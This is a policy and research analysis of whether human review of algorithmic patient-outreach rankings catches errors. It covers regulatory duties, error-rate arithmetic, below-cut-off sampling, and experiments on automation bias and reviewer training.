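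The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes the information such a review needs. The supplier should state the software's purpose, intended users, intended patients and inputs, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in validation. The reviewer should also be able to see relevant facts about the individual patient, including which data are missing. For the man with worsening heart failure, a warning that his record is nearly empty would be more useful than a low score.

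The label "High" alone would not meet this standard. Clinical recommendations meant for a clerk would not meet it either, because the exclusion covers software that supports health professionals. A ranking that fits neither exclusion may be a medical device, and most of the resulting duties would then fall on the manufacturer.

The FDA's standard covers what the software allows a nurse to do. It does not require her to open the explanation, and software can meet the standard even if she never does.

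### Federal providers

OCR's rule covers programmes that HHS funds or runs. The Veterans Health Administration belongs to a different department. Its prediction-based outreach programmes come under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI.

The strictest requirements in M-25-21 are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Effects on health and on access to government services count. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an American agency cannot avoid these requirements by adding human oversight, whereas a British hospital can keep a decision outside Article 22A by adding meaningful human involvement.

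A ranking that determines which veterans a clinical team contacts about a serious risk probably counts as high-impact. A ranking for routine appointment reminders probably does not, unless a veteran who missed the call would lose access to care.

For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before use, complete an impact assessment and monitor performance afterwards. It must also:

- give the people who operate the system enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks
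- ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use
- offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and required them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. It does not require a person to check every name before anyone makes a call. The right of appeal leads to review of an individual case, but it is of little use to a veteran the system never flagged.

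### California and Colorado

California defines human involvement much as the ICO does. Under its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, the person involved must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover significant decisions, including those that provide or deny health care services. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

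These regulations will cover few outreach lists. The privacy law behind them exempts patient information that federal or state medical privacy law already protects, and it does not apply to government bodies or, in general, to non-profit organisations. The regulations therefore do not cover the state's own ranking of Medi-Cal members. They might cover a company that ranked the users of a wellness app for offers of care, if medical privacy law did not protect its data.

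Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would give people the right to appeal an adverse "consequential decision", with human review where technically feasible. These include decisions that significantly affect the provision or denial of health care. For providers covered by federal health privacy law, the Act exempts some AI recommendations, but only if they are not high-risk and a health professional must act to carry them out. Legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 and have faced continued pressure to rewrite the Act, so a provider in Colorado should check the current statute.

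### Which duties reach each case

American law is most likely to require individual review when a patient could be denied care. The preamble to OCR's rule cites a requirement that private Medicare plans base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. California similarly requires a licensed professional to make these decisions for health plans. These duties do not extend to outreach lists, because prioritising patients for outreach does not deny anyone's request for care.

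The rules that cover outreach mostly let organisations choose how to oversee the tool. Section 92.210 lets a hospital review every patient, audit a sample, change the tool's inputs or stop using the tool, as long as its efforts are reasonable. M-25-21 requires oversight suited to the use, and requires individual review only when someone appeals. California's definition applies to each decision, but a business has to meet it only to keep that decision outside the regulations.

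This freedom makes some sense for discrimination, because a nurse who reads one patient's record cannot tell whether the tool ranks a whole group too low. Someone has to compare groups, including patients below the cut-off, to find that out.

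## What review can catch in principle

Some limits on human review follow from arithmetic and apply even to a careful, well-trained reviewer. In an invented example, a health service has 100,000 registered patients, and its prioritisation tool puts the top 2,000 on an outreach list for care coordination. Of these, 1,900 fit the programme and 100 are wrongful inclusions. Another 980 patients who fit the programme rank below the cut-off, so 1% of the 98,000 people there are omissions. A real service would not know how many patients on or off the list fit the programme.

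### Reviewing only the list

A nurse who checks all 2,000 names can at best remove the 100 wrongful inclusions. She will find none of the 980 omissions.

The nurse also cannot work out from the list how many suitable patients it omits. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any process in which a first filter decides what people will look at. The nurse would read the same 2,000 records and reach the same findings whether nobody below the cut-off fits the programme or everybody does, so her findings cannot rule out either case.

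AmbuFlex, a Danish system that replaces fixed outpatient appointments with questionnaires, is an example of one-sided review. *Patient-reported outcome (PRO) measurements in chronic and malignant diseases* (Hjollund, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Patients answer at home, and the software codes each answer green, yellow or red. A single red answer makes the whole questionnaire red, and a questionnaire is green only if every answer is green. In seven versions of the system, including one for epilepsy, no clinician reads the green questionnaires, and the software sends the patient another one after a set interval. Clinicians read the yellow ones, and in epilepsy they decided that 62% of those needed no further contact. Their review corrects many false alarms, but it cannot identify patients whom the software wrongly coded green.

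Schougaard, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *AmbuFlex*, report that clinicians who set the thresholds aimed to miss almost nobody and worried less about false alarms. Only 12% of 8,256 epilepsy questionnaires came out green. Patients can also ask for contact, which overrides a green result. An outreach ranking usually lacks this safeguard, since patients may not know the ranking exists.

In 14 other versions of AmbuFlex, clinicians read the green questionnaires too. They made no further contact after 83% of the green questionnaires in kidney disease (a figure based on only about a dozen questionnaires) and cancelled the planned appointment after 75% of those in type 1 diabetes. The rest cannot all be counted as software errors, because the clinicians may have acted on blood tests or out of caution, but a clinic that left green results to the software would never have looked at those cases.

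### When review improves a list

Reviewers also make mistakes, so a review can leave a list worse than it was. Whether it does depends on three rates:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of listed patients who do not belong there
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of those patients whom the reviewer removes
- *f*, the wrongful removal rate: the share of correctly listed patients whom she removes by mistake.

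For each patient on the list, review corrects *e* × *d* errors on average and creates (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It reduces the total only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, *e* is 5%. Suppose the nurse has a detection rate of 40% and a wrongful removal rate of 3%. She removes 40 of the 100 wrongful inclusions, but also 57 of the 1,900 patients who belong on the list. That leaves 60 wrongful inclusions and 57 new omissions, so the errors rise from 100 to 117, not counting the 980 omissions she never sees.

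The 3% rate applies to 19 times as many patients as the detection rate does, so the nurse would have to find 57% of the wrongful inclusions to break even. The table shows how the result changes with each rate.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Wrongful removal rate | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 40 | 57 | 100 → 117 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 60 | 57 | 100 → 97 |
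| 5% | 40% | 1% | 40 | 19 | 100 → 79 |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 160 | 48 | 400 → 288 |

The last row resembles the American screening list from which staff removed more than a fifth of the names. Even a mediocre review greatly improves a list that poor, but a reviewer has to be more accurate to improve on a better tool.

These calculations assume that the service leaves the removed patients' places empty. If it instead offers the 97 places in the first row to the next patients in the ranking, at least 58 of those patients would have to be suitable for the programme for the new list to contain a greater number of suitable patients than the tool's original list of 2,000.

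*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that if an AI tool is more accurate than the person using it, and the person changes the outcome only where the two disagree, the pair beats the tool only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones. The paper tests this on seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

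The condition failed in four of the seven studies. In one, radiologists reading knee scans overruled the tool correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. The tool alone was correct in 80% of cases, and the radiologists with its help in 77%. They avoided about two-thirds of the tool's errors but also rejected about a fifth of its correct answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, by contrast, the doctors alone were right 79% of the time, the tool alone 78%, and the two together 88%.

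These percentages do not carry over to a nurse checking an outreach list, because diagnosis is a different task and several of the studies used a simulated tool. The condition still applies, because it only requires counting right and wrong overrides.

### When one error is worse than the other

A simple count gives equal weight to a wasted call and a lost place. If wrongly removing a patient is *k* times as bad as wrongly including one, review helps only when *e* × *d* is greater than *k* × (1 − *e*) × *f*.

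For reminder calls, *k* is probably well above 1, because a wrongful removal may lead to a missed appointment, while a wrongful inclusion takes a few minutes of a clerk's time. With *k* at 5, the nurse's 57 wrongful removals count as 285, against 40 errors corrected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari go further and treat whatever a filter misses as lost for good. That assumption is too strong for most outreach, since a patient may rank higher next month or her doctor may refer her.

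For care coordination, wrongful inclusion and wrongful removal are closer to equally bad, because a wrongly included patient can take a place that someone else needed. Some wrongful inclusions are also harmful in themselves, such as an invitation addressed to a patient who has died. In the example, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful inclusion is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

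A service can also try to lower *f* by requiring reviewers to cite a specific reason for removing a patient, such as the date of a completed screening test, and to keep anyone they are unsure about. Reviewers will probably catch fewer wrongful inclusions this way, but the third row of the table shows the benefit of a low *f*.

### What the hours buy

If each record takes three minutes, reviewing the list takes 100 hours. For a list that changes every month, that is more than half of a full-time job. Reviewing the 98,000 patients below the cut-off would take 4,900 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

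The 100 hours of review produce 40 correct removals, at two and a half hours each. If the list were for three-minute reminder calls, those removals would save two hours of calling. Even if the nurse never removed anyone by mistake, making the unnecessary calls would take far less time than the review. A place in care coordination may take up many hours of a team's time, so the same review could save more time there than it uses.

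Reviewers can save time by reading only the doubtful cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, model a system that uses two thresholds to accept the clear cases at one end, reject those at the other and send the rest to people. They find that beyond some point extra review brings little benefit. In the example, a nurse could read the records ranked from 1,501 to 2,500 in 50 hours, and half of those patients would be below the cut-off. She would still miss someone like the man with the nearly empty record, who may rank close to the bottom.

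### Sampling below the line

Reviewers can estimate how common omissions are from a random below-the-line sample, without reading all 98,000 records. If 1% of the patients below the cut-off are omissions, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes none is about 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 299. A sample of 299 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one omission, and takes about 15 hours to review.

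On average, the sample would include only three of the 980 omissions, so it measures the problem but reaches few of the missed patients. A nurse who wants to help as many of them as possible would do better to look just below the cut-off or among nearly empty records. But she could not draw reliable conclusions from that search about the patients she did not choose.

If a reviewer reads *n* random records and finds no omissions, she can be 95% confident that the omission rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), according to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula. For 299 records, that limit is just under 1%. The "rule of three" is a common shortcut that puts the limit at 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where a side effect that nobody saw in a trial may still exist.

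A limit of 1% still allows for nearly 980 omissions. With that many, the tool would have found only about two-thirds of the patients who fit the programme. To rule out more than 100 omissions, the nurse would have to check about 2,900 records and find no omissions. That would take 145 hours, longer than reviewing the list itself. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of records needed grows with the size of the unlisted group divided by the number of omissions to rule out, even if the auditor chooses each record based on the earlier ones.

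*Digital Symptom Reporting for Treatment Readiness Before Daratumumab* (Rosenberg, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind in Denmark. Patients with a blood cancer filled in a symptom questionnaire before each treatment, and an algorithm coded the results green or red. Nurses assessed the same patients without seeing the results. All 142 green questionnaires matched a decision to go ahead with treatment. The rule of three puts the upper limit on disagreement at 2.1%, but the true limit is higher because the questionnaires came from at most 30 patients and were not independent. The nurses' usual judgement, which was the standard for comparison, may also have missed something.

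The 299 figure also holds only if the nurse recognises every omission in the records she reads. If she recognises only 40% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 70%, and she would need to read 748 records to bring it back to 95%.

It also matters whether the nurse checking records knows which ones the tool rejected. Lawyers have long sampled the documents that a search left out to estimate "elusion", the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions an early practice of sampling 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if the people assessing a sample know or can guess the earlier coding, nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. A nurse who knows that all her records ranked low may expect to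 find nothing. Mixing in records of some patients the tool did list, and hiding the ranks, would help prevent this.

### Faults that no single record shows

Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 patients speak little English and are as likely as everyone else to need the programme, so they make up 576 of the 2,880 patients who fit it. The tool relies on past appointments, which these patients find harder to book. It lists 190 of the 576 (33%) but 1,710 of the other 2,304 (74%).

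A nurse who opens the record of one omitted patient from this group will see few appointments and a low score that looks reasonable. The tool also leaves out about a quarter of the suitable patients who speak English well, so a single omission is not evidence of a language problem. A reviewer can see the fault only by comparing the rates for the two groups, 33% and 74%.

For this reason, researchers usually define such faults by comparing groups. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) separates random mistakes from systematic patterns, which become visible after averaging over each group. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020) counts a group bias only when a performance measure differs significantly between groups.

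Reviewers can easily compare a group's share of the list with its share of registered patients. In the example, the group makes up 20% of registered patients but only about 10% of the list. This is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a fault, because real groups may differ in need. Confirming a fault requires records from below the cut-off, and many more than 299. A random sample of 299 would include about 60 patients from the group, with one omission among them on average and two among everyone else. The service could not distinguish that difference from chance, so it would need a separate, larger sample from each group it is concerned about.

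Removing group information from the tool does not solve the problem either. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who sees one case at a time, with a prediction for each. If she starts with a mistaken belief about a group, a prediction that ignores the group gives her no reason to correct it, and the gap between groups in her decisions can be wider than with a prediction that takes the group into account. In the paper's experiment, people estimated test-takers' maths scores with the help of an average for similar test-takers. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had done better. The gap disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women. The Manchester supplier removed sex and ethnicity from its model, but this could not guarantee that clerks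 would treat the patients on the list equally.

### A reviewer who reads the same record

If a woman has had bowel cancer screening but it is missing from her record, the tool will list her as overdue, and a nurse who opens the same record will agree. The nurse's agreement doesn't confirm that she is overdue, because both rely on the same incomplete record.

If 60 of the 100 wrongful inclusions in the invented example come from faulty records, a nurse who reads only the records can find at most 40, however careful she is. Two independent reviewers who each caught 40% of errors would together catch 64%, but two who rely on the same records can still catch at most 40%. *JABER* (2026), a paper on checking data labels, similarly argues that when AI judges share training data or instructions, their agreement may reflect a shared bias, and several judgements may contain much less independent evidence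 than their number suggests.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this formally. The person and the tool each hold some cues, or pieces of evidence about the right answer. A person who weighs all the evidence perfectly does at least as well as the tool alone, and does better unless the tool already has every cue she has. A nurse who reads only what the tool has read has few cues, if any, that the tool lacks. She may also treat the score and the record as two separate reasons to keep a patient on the list, and so count the same evidence twice. In the model, when their cues overlap heavily and the tool is weak, this mistake can make her less accurate than she would be without the tool.

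In practice, though, nurses may have information that the tool lacks, because they remember the patient or read free-text notes that the tool doesn't use. Based on the model, it may help to give reviewers more such information.

A Danish trial of remote kidney care suggests how much such information can matter. In *Remote Symptom Monitoring Using Patient-Reported Outcomes in Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease*, doctors assessed patients' questionnaires alongside clinical data such as blood tests and blood pressure. The clinical data were the main reason for 58% of contacts with patients, and questionnaire answers alone for 22%.

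For an outreach list, the extra information might come from another hospital's records, a national screening register or the patient. In the American screening programme, some people came off the list only after they reported an earlier screening.

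## Experiments on people checking algorithmic output

Whether review improves a list depends on how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly remove patients. These rates have to be measured, and experiments can help if the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Few experiments use anything like an outreach list, so most of the evidence comes from hiring, lending and diagnosis.

### Choosing people with a biased tool

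The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The staff earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

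A third of the staff decided without a tool. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told staff which tool they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed both tools equally, but not very closely. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The tools still changed the results. People favoured women when deciding alone, showed no gender preference with the fair tool, and favoured men with the generic tool.

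The reviewers in this experiment rejected many of the tool's recommendations, but their choices were still biased in the same direction as the tool. Frequent overrides are therefore not evidence that reviewers are removing a bias. The experiment does not show how often reviewers detect errors, because the researchers planted no individual errors and the discrimination was visible only in averages over thousands of choices.

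*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to an outreach list. The researchers gave 528 people in the United States sets of five résumés and four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, two were from another racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the simulated AI never recommended him.

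People chose the two groups at similar rates when the AI gave balanced recommendations or none. When it recommended only one group for a high-status job, that group made up the majority of people's choices about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Some people who rated the recommendations as poor also shifted towards them.

This is far more deference than the European staff showed. One likely reason is that the qualified candidates were so similar that following the AI had no downside and saved effort. The result is therefore better evidence of how people break ties than of whether they would accept a bad candidate over a good one. Ties matter for outreach because patients just above and below a cut-off may look very similar.

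People also made mistakes that the AI had not suggested. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the researchers excluded those trials from the analysis.

### Finding planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a health service's office work. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Their detection rate of about a third is well below the 57% that the nurse in the earlier example needed to break even.

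Wrong diagnostic suggestions can be just as hard to resist. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
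|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column does not exactly measure how often radiologists detected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could reject one and then choose another wrong category. The baseline is also radiologists' performance with correct suggestions, not their performance alone. Even so, the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

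*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises an experiment on wound assessment with 223 doctors and nurses. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, but staff with longer work experience were less susceptible to it.

People seem to trust a weak tool only slightly less than a strong one, which leaves them poorly protected from its errors. Tajima reports experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Those told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it about 82% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed about 75% of the time. In a related experiment, people agreed with a model that was right half the time almost as often as with one that was right 80% of the time (64% against 66%). People would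 have made some of the same predictions without the model, but telling reviewers a tool's error rate probably won't be enough to make them check it properly.

People can check output much better when they have something independent to compare it with. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person correcting such a note may have the recording or remember the conversation. Omissions are harder to find than wrong statements, according to the same paper, because the person checking has to notice something that isn't there.

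In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI alone was better. For outreach, this favours giving reviewers cases where they know something the tool does not.

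### When errors are rare

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with only 5% of the names in the invented outreach list. This difference matters because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The low-prevalence effect is known from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too.

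Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Low prevalence made people require much more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion), but it did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other items (their sensitivity).

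This reluctance can be useful. Suppose a nurse with a balanced criterion would flag 84% of the 100 wrongful inclusions on the invented list, but also 16% of the 1,900 patients who belong there. That would leave 16 wrongful inclusions and create about 300 omissions, for a total of more than 300 errors. With a stricter criterion, she would flag 50% of the wrongful inclusions and 2.3% of the patients who belong there, leaving 50 wrongful inclusions and creating about 43 omissions, for a total of about 93 errors. These percentages come from the standard model of such decisions, with the two groups two standard deviations apart.

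When targets are rare, people tend to become more reluctant to report them. This low-prevalence effect is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a weapon. When a nurse checks an outreach list for unsuitable patients, a false alarm is often the worse mistake because it removes a suitable patient. The effect is more worrying when the nurse checks a sample of patients below the tool's cut-off, where the rare targets are patients the tool wrongly left out. If the nurse becomes reluctant to report them, the tool will look better than it is.

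There are several reasons not to apply the 30% figure directly to outreach:

- Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told people after every trial whether they were right. Nurses seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them.
- Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias.
- Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of searches. That range covers the wrongful inclusions in the example, but the omissions, at 1%, are near the edge of the evidence.

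Reading records is also a different task from searching an image. If the nurse only has to check whether a screening date is less than two years old, the effect should be small because the task needs little judgement. Deciding whether a patient "fits the programme" is more like sorting cases into categories. In some sorting experiments without feedback, people stretched a category to include borderline cases as it became rarer, which is the opposite of what we would expect from visual search. A nurse who sees few unsuitable patients might therefore start removing borderline ones, which would raise her wrongful removal rate.

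A service should expect its reviewers' detection rate to change with the quality of the list, so a rate measured on a poor list may not apply to a good one.

### Changing the task

**Judging before seeing the score** has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. People liked the most effective designs least, which could matter to a nurse with 2,000 records to read.

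Some services withhold the tool's assessment for the same reason. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a programme in which a model selected whose images radiologists read immediately but gave them no advice about the images. The team hoped to limit anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement, but did not test whether this worked. Hiding the score from an outreach reviewer is harder, because a patient's place on the list reveals that the score was high. Including unlisted patients among the cases to review would help.

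**Having to give a reason** may make people more careful, although the best-known evidence concerns accountability in general. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors than the others. A "reason" box on a form is a weaker demand, particularly if a reviewer can enter "agree with tool" every time.

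**Explanations** have helped people check algorithmic output less than hoped. In a 2023 vignette study in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when an image showed what had influenced the model's output. The images recovered little of the loss, even though some highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

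The European staff also had an explanation for every recommendation, with a grade for each characteristic. The generic tool still influenced their choices, even though its display showed that it marked women down. Everyone who used a tool had these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

Good structured information may help people rank things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), 20 people each ranked two sets of three conference papers, one set with a checklist that an AI had filled in for each paper. With the checklists, they ordered 22% of pairs differently from the conference. Without them, they did so for 48% of pairs, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers planted no errors in the checklists, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice false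 information.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work independently. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. In one, two people searched together, but this did not improve detection of rare targets. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback, which also increased false alarms.

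Researchers have also tried adding known cases to keep people alert, much as a service might seed errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that these "catch trials" did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A service can still use seeded errors to measure what share of errors reviewers find, but it should not count on them to raise that share. Adding many seeded errors also makes errors more common, so the measured detection rate may be higher than usual.

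### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a stronger conclusion from results like these. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. In his view, such policies do harm because they make flawed tools seem safe and shift responsibility from the agency and the developer to reviewers, who get blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

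Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public could then review that justification. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre experiment, takes a related view and recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that includes technical measures, organisational rules and monitoring of outcomes.

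One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A nurse can explain to a patient why nobody called her, and may also notice that she needs help for a reason that isn't in any record. These benefits don't depend on a high error detection rate, but they do require the nurse to have real authority, and they reach only patients who get the nurse's attention.

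Another reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Reviewers greatly improved the dictated notes, and in the study of spinal X-rays described earlier, doctors using the tool did better than either doctors or the tool alone. The results depend on what the reviewer knows and how good the tool is, so it is too strong to say that people in general can't oversee algorithms. But this variation also supports Green's proposal to require evidence for each use.

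A better-drafted mandate could also answer part of the objection. For example, a token signature would not satisfy the ICO's draft criteria. But none of those criteria sets a minimum detection rate, so a hospital could meet them all with a nurse who finds a tenth of the errors.

It can also be hard to show that oversight has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and that people disagree about this when the question is fairness. It considers expert testimony the only viable form of proof for now. This is less of a problem for stale records, because whether a patient has had her screening test is a matter of fact.

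The harm Green describes also depends on what the tool replaces. If a practice now invites patients in alphabetical order of surname, a flawed ranking with weak review may still be an improvement. Showing this requires comparing the two methods, even if someone reviews the ranking. Green's demand for evidence seems right for outreach and relatively easy to meet, since a service can measure how many known errors its reviewers find.

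### From the laboratory to an outreach list

None of these experiments had a nurse read through a list of 2,000 patients to decide who should get a call. The 2026 protocol *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* describes a planned study that comes a little closer. Clinicians will rank ten patients by urgency before they see any model's output, and the study will compare their rankings with the models'. But ten patients are few enough to hold in mind at once, and none are hidden below a cut-off.

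The experimenters also chose how often the tool was wrong and in what way. A planted error usually leaves some trace a careful person could find, such as a contradiction between a draft reply and the patient's chart. An error that comes from a faulty record often leaves none, so staff doing outreach may catch a smaller share of errors than participants do in the laboratory. They could also catch a larger share, because a practice nurse may have known a patient for years, whereas participants don't know the people they are judging and their mistakes harm nobody.

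Most sessions were short. Wilson and colleagues' participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole experiment, and the European staff made 12 choices. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Reviewers may become complacent, tire of alerts or gradually learn when the tool is reliable, so the effect after a year could be quite different from the effect in the first week.

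A common trial design can hide this change. It shows each reviewer the tool's advice on a random selection of cases and compares her decisions on those with her decisions on the rest. If using the tool has already changed how she judges cases without advice, those cases no longer show how she would have worked if she had never seen it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people to start and stop using the tool at different times, with some using it throughout and others never. A service could then separate the effect of first exposure from the effect of habit, and see how well reviewers work after losing the tool.

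## How reviewers should be trained

Practice on a tool's actual mistakes has better experimental support than lectures or warnings about its limits. But the experiments come from simulated control rooms, airports and diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about how to train someone to check an outreach list.

### Practising on a tool's failures

In the most informative experiments, from the Berlin Institute of Technology, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The students could check each diagnosis by opening the system's readings.

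Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe an early experiment in which some students saw a diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful than the others when the aid raised no alarm.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the opposite kind of practice with 23 students, about half of whom trained with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm. When the aid first missed a fault in the test session, 18% of this group missed it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The practice did not make students less likely to follow wrong diagnoses, which 74% did, with similar numbers in both groups. A reviewer who practises only on wrongful inclusions may therefore get no better at spotting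 omissions.

A larger experiment tested whether the benefit lasts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 students use the aid for either half an hour or two hours, and the aid gave half of each group a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students with that early experience followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44.

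In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure checked more of the necessary readings throughout (97% against 92%), even as their trust in the aid recovered. The evidence that they caught more errors is weaker. After half an hour, none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After two hours, the figures were 2 and 3. These numbers are too small to show whether the advantage wore off, and nobody tested the students weeks later.

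Opening the right information was not always enough either. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. A nurse could open a record that contains a recent screening date and still leave the patient on the list.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier research that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because practice reduced the errors, at least for a while, but some people still made them.

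Showing reviewers a tool's failures can also make them too suspicious of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the tool was performing as expected. An outreach reviewer who is too suspicious will remove patients who belong on the list, so practice should include plenty of correct rankings.

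### Knowledge, confidence and errors caught

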